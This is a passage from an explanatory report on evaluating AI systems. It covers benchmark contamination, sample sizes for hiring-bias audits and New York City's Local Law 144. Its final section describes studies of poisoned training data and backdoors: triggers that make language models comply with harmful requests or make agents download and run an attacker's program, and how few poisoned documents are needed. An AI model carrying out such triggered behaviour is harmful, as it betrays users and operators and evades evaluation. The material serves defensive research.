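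An evaluator who knew what share of the questions the model had seen in training, and its accuracy on those, could calculate its accuracy on the unseen ones. Usually the evaluator knows only the overall score of 0.67. If the model had seen 40% of the questions instead of 20%, with the same accuracy on those it had seen, that score would mean an accuracy of only 48% on the unseen ones.

Contamination can let a model score higher than faulty questions should allow. OpenAI first noticed signs of it in SWE-bench Verified when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the parameter had been added to the program around version 4.1 or 4.2, a detail the model could have learned from the release notes.

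### Searching the training data

An evaluator with full access to the training data can search it directly for the test questions. The usual method is to cut each question into short overlapping sequences and look for exact matches. OpenAI used sequences of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4.

An exact search can raise false alarms, for example when a question quotes a Wikipedia article that the model read without ever seeing the question. More seriously, it misses questions that someone has reworded. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how many by searching the open training data of Olmo 3:

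1. They converted 1% of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data into numerical summaries of meaning.
2. For each test question, they found the training passages with the most similar summaries.
3. They asked a language model whether learning to solve the passage would be enough to solve the test question, and checked a sample of its verdicts by hand.

They found at least one such "semantic duplicate" for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems they tested from the programming site CodeForces. They also tried the filters that developers have described publicly. The best removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and none removed more than 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. At least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in one of Olmo 3's post-training datasets. Olmo 3's developers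 have since fixed this error.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested how much training on reworded questions affects benchmark scores. They split each of three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on altered versions of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see whether it had learned anything more general. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

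| Benchmark | Before training | Half it trained on | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories), regenerated | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 → 29.3 |
| MBPP, rewritten | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on the half it had not trained on. The contamination formula assumes that seeing some questions has no effect on performance on the others. If it raises scores on the others, a is inflated too, and removing the seen questions from the test will not recover the model's true ability. In a more realistic experiment, 10,000 training examples included four rewritten versions of each question in one half of MuSR, roughly the rate the team estimated for MBPP duplicates in Olmo 3's data. Three models trained on this data still scored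 10–11 points higher on the other half than the same models trained on clean data.

It is debatable whether all of this should count as contamination. One of the MBPP duplicates is a program that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise, and a model that learns it from a textbook has learned something useful. The MBPP gains also carried over to the related benchmark, which suggests real progress in programming. The MuSR gains did not carry over, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related test. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that benchmark gains are partly shallow, without claiming that they are illusory.

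### Looking for traces in the model

Most developers keep their training data secret. Unless a developer can prove that it excluded a test from that data, an evaluator has to look for signs of the test in the model's behaviour. This is a special case of membership inference, which estimates whether a given item was in a model's training data.

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, used the order of the questions. A benchmark usually appears online in one fixed order. If the order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file has no reason to find it more probable than any other. Their test works as follows:

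1. Split the published benchmark into about 50 blocks of neighbouring questions.
2. Have the model compute the log probability of each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the questions within the block many times and take the average log probability of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract this average from the published order's figure.
5. Use a statistical test to check whether the differences, averaged over all blocks, are greater than zero by more than chance would explain.

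To validate the method, they trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on text in which they had planted ten benchmarks. The test detected all seven that appeared at least ten times and missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, it began to detect some benchmarks that appeared twice and became reliable at around four copies. They then applied the test to several public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination. The clearest evidence was for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, but they warned that even this was borderline given how many tests they had run.

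The evaluator needs the model's log probabilities, so the method does not work on a service that returns only text. It also detects only word-for-word copies in the published order, so it would miss questions that a developer shuffled before training on them. It can raise a false alarm if the published order was not arbitrary, for instance because the questions are numbered.

An evaluator with ordinary black-box access can try to make the model recite the test. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns. Other models judged how much the three revealed and checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their official fixes, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. This method misses anything a model learned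 from but cannot recite. It can also produce false positives, because models can sometimes reproduce text they never trained on.

Wrong answer keys can help detect overlap between test and training data, because a model is unlikely to arrive at many of them independently. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the faulty keys they had detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developer had trained it on 40 million pairs of replies from public datasets, which may have included the test items. But the developer might instead have tuned the model to do well on the benchmark without training it on the test items, and it isn't possible to tell which happened from the model's answers alone.

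### Writing parallel questions

Evaluators can also write new questions of the same kind and check whether the model does worse on them, which requires only black-box access. The score on the new questions directly measures a in the contamination formula, and the drop from the old test is c·(m − a), or 7 points in the example above.

The difficulty is making the new test exactly as hard as the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tried to match the difficulty of GSM8K. Human writers produced 2,108 new problems with the same range of solution steps. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After further checks, 1,205 problems remained. People asked to pick the new problem out of a group of five succeeded 22%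 of the time, barely better than chance. In 15 minutes, people solved slightly more new problems than old ones, so the new set was probably a little easier.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, although the new test was written to match the old one in difficulty. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size did worse on the new test, and scores tended to drop further for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both. Zhang and colleagues thought these models probably reasoned well enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones, though their developers may instead have been more careful about contamination.

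If a model scores 67% on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions and 60% on 1,205 new ones, the 7-point drop has a margin of error of nearly 4 points. With test sets of this size, a 2-point drop could easily be due to chance.

Parallel questions can also fail to detect that a model was trained on the benchmark. In the MuSR experiment, training on half of the benchmark raised scores on the other half equally, so new questions in the same style would probably have shown no drop. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend adding a different benchmark from the same field, because a model that improves only on the original may have made narrow gains.

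### Whether private tests solve the problem

Keeping test questions secret prevents the most common kind of accidental overlap, in which a developer collects the test along with the rest of the web, and it requires no access to the model beyond black-box queries. But secrecy makes errors in the questions harder to find, and questions leak as evaluators use them.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is almost entirely private. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and after second reviews of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version released that June changed 135 of the original 350 problems and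 dropped another 12, 42% in total. Public benchmarks can also contain errors for years, but outsiders such as Gema and colleagues were able to find them, whereas outsiders had little of FrontierMath to check because only 12 of its problems were published.

A private test may also be less private for some developers than for others. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. A developer whose models were being tested could therefore decide whether an independent auditor saw the questions. The 50 held-out solutions allow a fairer test, but the sample is small,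 so a score of 60% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 46% to 72%.

Using a private test gradually exposes it. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send their questions to the developers' servers. They thought the developers were unlikely to train on the questions, but held some back in case that happened.

Scores alone can reveal information about a private test. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model to a private test of 500 questions and publishes the best result. If all 20 have a true accuracy of 60% and make unrelated mistakes, the best will score about 64% by luck. Versions of one model tend to make similar mistakes, so the gain in practice would be smaller, but it grows with every extra submission.

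Tests need less secrecy when their questions have a known publication date. *JFinBench* (2026) draws its questions from the latest Japanese financial certification exams and can be updated as new exams appear. A model cannot have trained on an exam published after its training data was collected, but the evaluator has to know when the developer stopped collecting data, including for post-training, and usually has to rely on the developer's own statement. New exams may also closely resemble old ones or differ in difficulty, which complicates comparisons between years. Frequent updates can introduce errors as well. Human reviewers of *JFinBench* found cases where software had mistaken conditions in a question for the answer options, or had copied "continued on the next page" into the text.

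Delayed publication is a compromise between keeping test questions secret and making them public. Zhang and colleagues promised to release their questions by June 2025, or earlier if three open models with different origins scored 95% on them. Outsiders could then check the answers, but only after other people had relied on the scores.

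## How much data is needed to limit bias and to measure it

A test can hide bias if it includes too few people from some groups, even if its answers are correct and no model has seen it. The best-known case concerns software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined two collections of faces that researchers used for testing and found that 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in them had lighter skin. On the second collection, a system that misclassified 1% of lighter-skinned faces and 20% of darker-skinned faces would still be right 96% of the time.

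Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced collection of face photographs and used it to test three commercial gender classification systems. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The researchers could measure this gap with the new test data but could not explain it, because they could not see which photographs the companies had used for training.

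The amount of training data a developer needs to serve each group well is separate from the number of test cases an evaluator needs to notice a difference between groups. Even if a developer trained on plenty of data about every group, an audit may be too small to confirm that the model treats them alike.

### Three causes of a gap in error rates

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the difference between two groups' error rates into three parts. They imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a different random sample of the same size. For each person, they compare an individual model's prediction with the majority prediction of all the models, and the majority prediction with the best one that anybody could make from the recorded information. This gives three sources of error:

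- Noise (N) is the error that even the best possible prediction would make, because the recorded information does not settle the outcome.
- Statistical bias (B) is the error that arises when the majority prediction differs from the best possible one, often because the model is too simple to fit the group.
- Variance (V) is the error that arises when individual models depart from the majority because they happened to train on different samples.

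For groups 0 and 1, the gap is

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

When predictions are yes-or-no and the majority is wrong, a model that disagrees with the majority is right, so the formula counts its disagreement as negative variance.

Suppose the hiring model from earlier sections has these error rates:

| Applicants | Noise | Statistical bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
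| Under 55 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 9% |
| Over 55 | 8% | 3% | 7% | 18% |

Variance accounts for 6 of the 9 points between the groups. It shrinks as the company adds similar records, because each record then has less influence on the model. With unlimited records, the gap would still be 3 points. To reduce those 3 points, the company would need a model that suits older applicants better, or new information about them, such as work samples. A larger dataset can reduce statistical bias indirectly, by making it safer to use a more flexible model, but more records of the same kind cannot reduce noise.

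Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on 32,561 census records, training a model to predict who earned over $50,000 a year. The model missed high earners more often if they were women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced this gap by 40%, but the researchers estimated that about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. The model also wrongly classed men as high earners more often than it did women, and the researchers expected a gap of about 8 points to remain in that error.

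They also predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from doctors' and nurses' notes. The error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4% of the data, rather than for White patients, who made up 70.8%. An evaluator could not have predicted this ranking from each group's share of the data.

Variance is the easiest part of a model's error to estimate, because a developer can retrain the model on different samples and compare the results. Noise and statistical bias are much harder to estimate. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that both depend on the best possible predictor, which researchers usually don't have. An outside evaluator without the training data cannot retrain the model, but could ask the developer for each group's error at several training-set sizes. If a group's error has stopped falling as the training set grows, more of the same data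 is unlikely to reduce it.

The whole calculation takes the recorded outcomes as correct, and Chen and colleagues leave historical bias in them outside their study.

### How a group's error falls as its data grows

After *Gender Shades*, some companies collected more photographs of the people their systems had failed on, and often improved overall accuracy as well. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how much a group gains from extra data:

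error for group g ≈ σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ

n_g is the number of training records from the group, and n is the number from everyone. The term with n_g represents what the model can learn only from the group's own records, and the term with n represents what it can learn from anyone's. The constant δ is the error that no amount of data would remove. The researchers estimate the other values for each group by training models on many different mixtures of data.

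The exponent p determines how quickly the group's own records help. If a developer collects four times as many of them, the n_g part shrinks to 4^(−p) of its previous size. Rolf and colleagues' estimates of p vary greatly:

| Task | Group | Estimated p | Reduction in the n_g part from four times the group's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the thing in the photo travel by air or land? | Animals | 0.47 | 48% |
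| Is a skin lesion malignant? | Patients aged 55 or over | 0.20 | 24% |
| Does a person earn over $50,000? | Women | 0.018 | 2% |

Such estimates are too unstable to serve as a standard for how much data is enough, and Rolf and colleagues warn against reading them literally. In one experiment, they used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, half from each of two genres, to decide what mixture of genres to collect next. Across ten random pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a new set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

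More recent experiments suggest that some groups hardly need to appear in the final stage of training. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. They then trained the models further on sets of constant size, in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. The X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether all or none of the further training images came from them. But the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training included none from that source.

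Alloula and colleagues attribute the difference to how a model represents the groups internally. A model that represents malignant lesions similarly for men and women can apply what it learns from one sex to the other, but a model whose representations are far apart needs examples of both. The pattern also held in models they trained from scratch, often with larger effects. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race made little difference, while balancing it by type of image raised accuracy by two or three percentage points.

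This gives an evaluator with white-box access something to check, but the evidence on language models is limited. The experiments with online comments covered only the classification of comments as toxic or not, and Alloula and colleagues leave the mixture of languages and subjects in large language models to future research. They also divided people into broad groups, so a model that is insensitive to the balance between white and non-white patients may still need more data from a particular ethnic group.

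### Whether training data has to be representative

Shen and colleagues argue that a representative dataset is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for an unbiased model. If a dataset contains few people from a minority, the developer can give those people's records more weight in training. No transparency law requires developers to disclose weighting that is part of the algorithm. An evaluator who checked only the make-up of the dataset would miss the weighting.

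In the experiments above, the X-ray model did well on older patients without seeing any in its further training, so matching the population was not necessary there. Matching the population isn't sufficient either, because it doesn't remove noise or correct prejudiced labels. A representative dataset can also be too small. If 5% of applicants are over 55, a perfectly representative set of 2,000 applications contains only 100 from that group, while an unrepresentative set of 200,000 in which they make up 1% contains 2,000.

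Matching the population's group proportions in the training data may not even give the best average accuracy. Under Rolf and colleagues' formula, if two groups are equally hard to learn about and p is 0.5, a group that makes up 5% of the population should supply about 12% of the training data. The first few hundred records from a small group improve the model more than the same number added to a large group.

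Weighting is a poor substitute for collecting data. If a developer has 20 applications from a group and counts each one 50 times, the total weight is that of 1,000 applications, but any oddity in those 20 also counts 50 times. Rolf and colleagues tried weighting on five datasets. It helped most when a group had very little data, though a well-chosen mixture of data would have helped more. It had little effect on two of the datasets and made the model worse on another.

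Shen and colleagues are therefore right that nobody should certify a model as unbiased just because its training data resembles the population, even though EU law requires representative data for high-risk systems. A shortage of data about a group is still a good reason to test the model on that group, and if the model does badly there, the shortage suggests a remedy.

The objection is much weaker for test data. To measure a group's selection rate, an auditor needs a representative sample of that group's applicants, and weighting cannot make up for kinds of applicant who are missing altogether. But the groups need not appear in their natural proportions, and it is better to include extra people from the small ones.

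### Which differences to measure

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group the tool selects most often. If a hiring model selects 50% of one group and 40% of another, the gap is 10 percentage points and the impact ratio is 0.80. Under the US government's four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The two measures can give different impressions, since selection rates of 5% and 4% also have a ratio of 0.80 but differ by only 1 percentage point.

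Neither measure accounts for who is qualified. If 60% of one group's applicants and 40% of another's were qualified, a model that selected exactly the qualified applicants would have a gap of 20 percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.67. It would satisfy a different standard, equalised odds, which requires the model to reject qualified applicants at the same rate in both groups and to accept unqualified applicants at the same rate in both. An auditor checking for equalised odds needs reliable judgements of who is qualified, as well as the model's decisions.

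Another standard is calibration, which means that an applicant with a score of 70% has a 70% chance of being qualified, whichever group they belong to. Chen and colleagues point out that a model generally cannot be calibrated for every group and also equalise both kinds of error. The exceptions are a perfect model and groups with the same proportion of qualified people. An auditor therefore has to choose a measure before deciding how much data to collect.

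People also care about more than large gaps. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent audits of language models concentrate on consequential settings such as hiring. The study sampled everyday activities instead, and asked people which disparities deserved attention without assuming that they would pick the largest.

### How many cases an audit needs

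If a model selects a share p₁ of n₁ applicants from one group and p₂ of n₂ from another, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured difference. Suppose the model selects 50% of 1,000 applicants from one group and 40% of 50 from another. The standard error is

√(0.00025 + 0.0048) = 0.071

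so the gap is 0.10 ± 0.14, which is anything from −0.04 to 0.24. The interval includes zero, so the auditor cannot rule out that the tool treats the groups equally, or even slightly favours the smaller one. Nor can the auditor rule out a gap of 24 points. The corresponding interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.57 to 1.13.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 50 applicants. Adding a million more applicants from the larger group would leave the margin at about ±0.14. If the true rates were 50% and 40%, an audit of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about 29% of the time.

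To narrow the margin to ±0.05 with equal numbers from each group, the auditor needs

n = 1.96² × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.05² ≈ 750

applicants per group, or 1,500 in all. If the smaller group makes up 5% of applicants and the auditor draws records at random, it takes about 7,800 records, of which about 390 come from the smaller group. An auditor who can look up applicants by group can therefore reach the same precision with a fifth of the records. This requires knowing people's groups in advance, which raises legal questions when the information is sensitive.

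A tool can select 60% of Black men and 60% of white women but only 40% of Black women and 40% of white men. If the four groups are the same size, it selects 50% of each sex and 50% of each race, so the auditor sees a difference only by examining combinations of race and sex. These combined groups are smaller, and smaller groups quickly require much more data to study. The next table assumes the same selection rates as before, 40% for the group in question and 50% for everyone else.

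| Group in question | Share of applicants | Random records needed for ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One ethnic group | 5% | 7,800 |
| Women in that group | 2.5% | 15,000 |
| Women over 55 in that group | 0.5% | 74,000 |

Examining many groups also produces false alarms. Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories make 14 groups, so comparing the group selected most often with each of the others takes 13 comparisons. If each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a fair tool would have nearly a 50% chance of producing at least one. The usual correction is to require stronger evidence from each comparison, which here more than doubles the number of cases needed for the same precision.

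These figures are minimums because they assume that every application is an independent random draw, whereas applications for the same job tend to resemble each other. Testing the model on pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex can reduce the amount of data needed, but it does not measure selection rates among real applicants.

### Trading data against access and computing power

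An auditor who cannot get more data might ask for deeper access to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far access and data can replace each other. In each of three audit tasks, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the model a probe could see, how many queries it could use and how many parameters it had, their measure of computing power.

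| | Estimating a fairness gap | Detecting manipulated answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24–72 billion parameters |
| Least access | The prediction | The prediction | The text of the reply |
| Most access | All three hidden layers | All three hidden layers | Internal activity at six depths |
| Queries | 4–100 per estimate | 1–1,400 per model | 100–3,000 transcripts per model |
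| Probe size | 500–200,000 parameters | 500–100,000 | About 1,200–30,000 |

Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a model's input and output. The researchers ran every combination of resources 64 times, varying the probe's random starting point and the data or models it worked with.

Each classifier was trained on 5,000 artificial records, with unequal treatment rewarded or penalised to produce a wide range of fairness gaps. The probe was trained on 1,155 of these classifiers and tested on estimating the demographic parity gap of others. Larger probes reduced the average error by 2–10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 4–10 points. Deeper access reduced it by only 1–3 points. This small effect is expected, because the gap is a difference between average outputs, and everyone can see the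 outputs.

Computing power mattered here partly because of the method. An auditor with plenty of cases can count selections, which takes almost no computing. Even with 50 queries from each group, the most in this task, counting would leave a margin of error of about ±20 points if selection rates were near 50%, so the probes had to use patterns learned from similar models. The smallest probes were also poorly suited to large samples, as some of those given 100 queries had layers only one unit wide.

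In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different but similar input, for which the model gave the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes given only predictions stayed at about 0.5 however many queries or parameters they had. On average, adding the model's raw score raised AUROC by 0.08, adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the one nearest the input raised it by a further 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model made little difference.

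Access to internal activity also mattered most for detecting lies. The researchers used recorded conversations in which some models had been instructed to deceive. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to internal activity reached an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.92 for probes that had only 100 transcripts but had access to one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, they reached 0.98. Additional layers added 0.01 or less on average, although for Mistral's model they kept improving the score.

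These probes did not learn to recognise lying in general. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. More transcripts often slightly worsened their results on unfamiliar lies, perhaps because the probes became more specialised. Increasing probe size 25-fold raised scores on unfamiliar lies by 0.03 on average.

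Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together, according to the purpose of the audit. Their results support this conclusion better than they support any specific estimate of how much of one resource can replace another. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and were trained on artificial data, so the numbers may not apply to a commercial hiring tool. The researchers did not vary access to training data. The charts of these trade-offs also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which an auditor with a single attempt should not expect to match.

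### New York City's hiring audits

The rules for New York City's hiring law, *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), require impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and their combinations, but set no minimum ratio. The auditor usually calculates the ratios from records supplied by employers or by the company that sells the tool. An employer can rely on an audit of several employers' pooled records if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Pooling gives the auditor more cases, but it can hide one employer's bad results.

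More data would not solve the problem of applicants who do not state their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 applicants from some group, and 600 of the 1,000 state their race. If the tool selected 270 of those 600, the audit would report a selection rate of 45% instead of 40%. The impact ratio relative to a group with a 50% rate would then appear to be 0.90 instead of 0.80. Ten times as many records with the same pattern would give the same wrong ratio with a narrower margin of error. The rules require the auditor to report how many people the audit left out for this reason.

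Auditors may also leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they explain why and publish the category's size and selection rate. The reason is that every ratio uses the selection rate of the most-selected group as its baseline, so a tiny group whose rate is high by chance can distort the ratios of all the others. If a tool happened to select 8 out of 10 people in one category, a group with a 50% selection rate would have an impact ratio of 0.63.

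A percentage is the wrong test of whether a group is too small, though. A category that makes up 1.9% of a million records contains 19,000 people, which is enough to measure its selection rate to within one point. The auditor may still omit its ratio. A category that makes up 3% of 500 records contains only 15 people. The auditor must report its ratio, even though its selection rate could easily be wrong by 25 points. A rule based on the number of people or the width of the confidence interval would avoid both problems.

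For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of New York City's measures, argues that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, half of each group might score above the median, giving a perfect impact ratio of 1. But if one group's scores were bunched near the median, an employer who interviewed only the top tenth of applicants might interview nobody from that group.

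According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), employers and vendors published only 19 audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether their tools fall under it, and outsiders cannot tell who is exempt.

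Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. But the published audits are an unrepresentative sample, because employers with bad results had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them. The audits therefore don't show that most hiring tools meet the four-fifths rule.

*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, found that auditors also had great difficulty obtaining data from employers and vendors, and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability among the main problems they met when building software to carry out these audits. They work for Eticas, an auditing company with a commercial interest in more thorough rules.

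New York City has done little to enforce Local Law 144. In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller called the responsible city agency's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, while the agency had found one. Fines start at $500. The agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

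## Poisoned training data and what ordinary tests miss

Poisoning is deliberate, unlike wrong answer keys, leaked test questions and small samples, which are usually accidents. Whoever does it normally wants nobody to notice. Researchers have mostly studied poisoning that creates a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) contrasts this with malware hidden in a model's files. Security software can scan the files for malicious code, but a backdoor needs none, because the model learns the behaviour in training.

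### Who could tamper with training data

Outsiders can change web pages that developers later train on. Many large image datasets contain only captions and web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years later. By then a domain name may have lapsed and a stranger may have bought it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M. An attack can succeed with far fewer images. When they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a private copy of the dataset and trained a model on it, 60% of the time the model misclassified the picture they had targeted.

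Wikipedia has a similar weakness, because developers train on copies that it publishes at regular intervals. A false edit that is live when Wikipedia copies the page stays in the copy, even if a moderator removes it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles this way, and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They added that bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures. They also searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them by buying lapsed domains, and found none.

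People can also add text to pages they don't control. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training dataset. In their sample of crawled pages, 3.4% had comment sections. When they inserted comments into stored copies of those pages, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of what remained passed the language and quality filters used for Olmo 3. The overall share is

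0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13% of pages. This is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's web-based training data. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, whose defences against automated comments would lower the figure, and other developers' filters may let through more or less. Advertisements turned out to be a dead end for an attacker, because their text does not appear in the crawled pages.

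Contractors who label training data can damage a model without adding any data. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) describes an attack that changes 3% of the labels on 50,000 small photographs but not the photographs themselves. When images from one class carried the attacker's trigger, the resulting model assigned 99.7% of them to another class the attacker had chosen. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only about three percentage points.

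Insiders have the most options, because an employee with access to the training system does not have to get anything past a crawler or a filter and can alter the training program or the weights instead of the data. An evaluator who found the whole dataset clean would not have ruled out that kind of tampering.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 documents intended to make it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

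The attack worked at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents and never with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training data, but only 0.00016% of the largest models' (420,000 of 260 billion tokens). If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the data, the largest models would have needed about 5,400 documents.

The same pattern appeared in post-training. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when they came with a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the attack worked. The poisoned model performed about as well as a clean one on standard benchmarks. It also nearly always behaved normally when a prompt contained a phrase similar to the trigger, so an evaluator who guessed the trigger almost correctly would probably see nothing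 wrong.

Backdoors can fade when training continues on clean data. In another experiment, a trigger made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German almost every time, but the success rate fell slowly during further pretraining. How fast it fell depended on how the researchers had spread the poisoned examples through the earlier training, though they had only three cases to compare. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic post-training, and they described earlier evidence on this as inconclusive.

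### Whether clean post-training removes a backdoor

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues ran that test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

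One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would appear naturally on Anthropic's computers. The table shows the share of triggered prompts on which the finished agent misbehaved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
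|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the figures much higher than the rate for a single attempt. An agent that misbehaved on 8% of independent attempts would misbehave at least once in 32 attempts 93% of the time. Hu and colleagues argue that measuring whether an agent misbehaves at least once is right because an agent in use encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

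Without the trigger, the agents misbehaved in none of their attempts at an ordinary set of test tasks, and in at most 0.06% of attempts at tasks that matched the triggered ones except for the missing trigger. Capability scores did not reveal the backdoor either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

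The file-path trigger is particularly hard for an outside evaluator to detect. An agent tested on the evaluator's own computers may never encounter such a path, but it would encounter one constantly at the company the attacker targeted. Testing in a close copy of the customer's environment would help, although the evaluator would have to know which customer and which details mattered.

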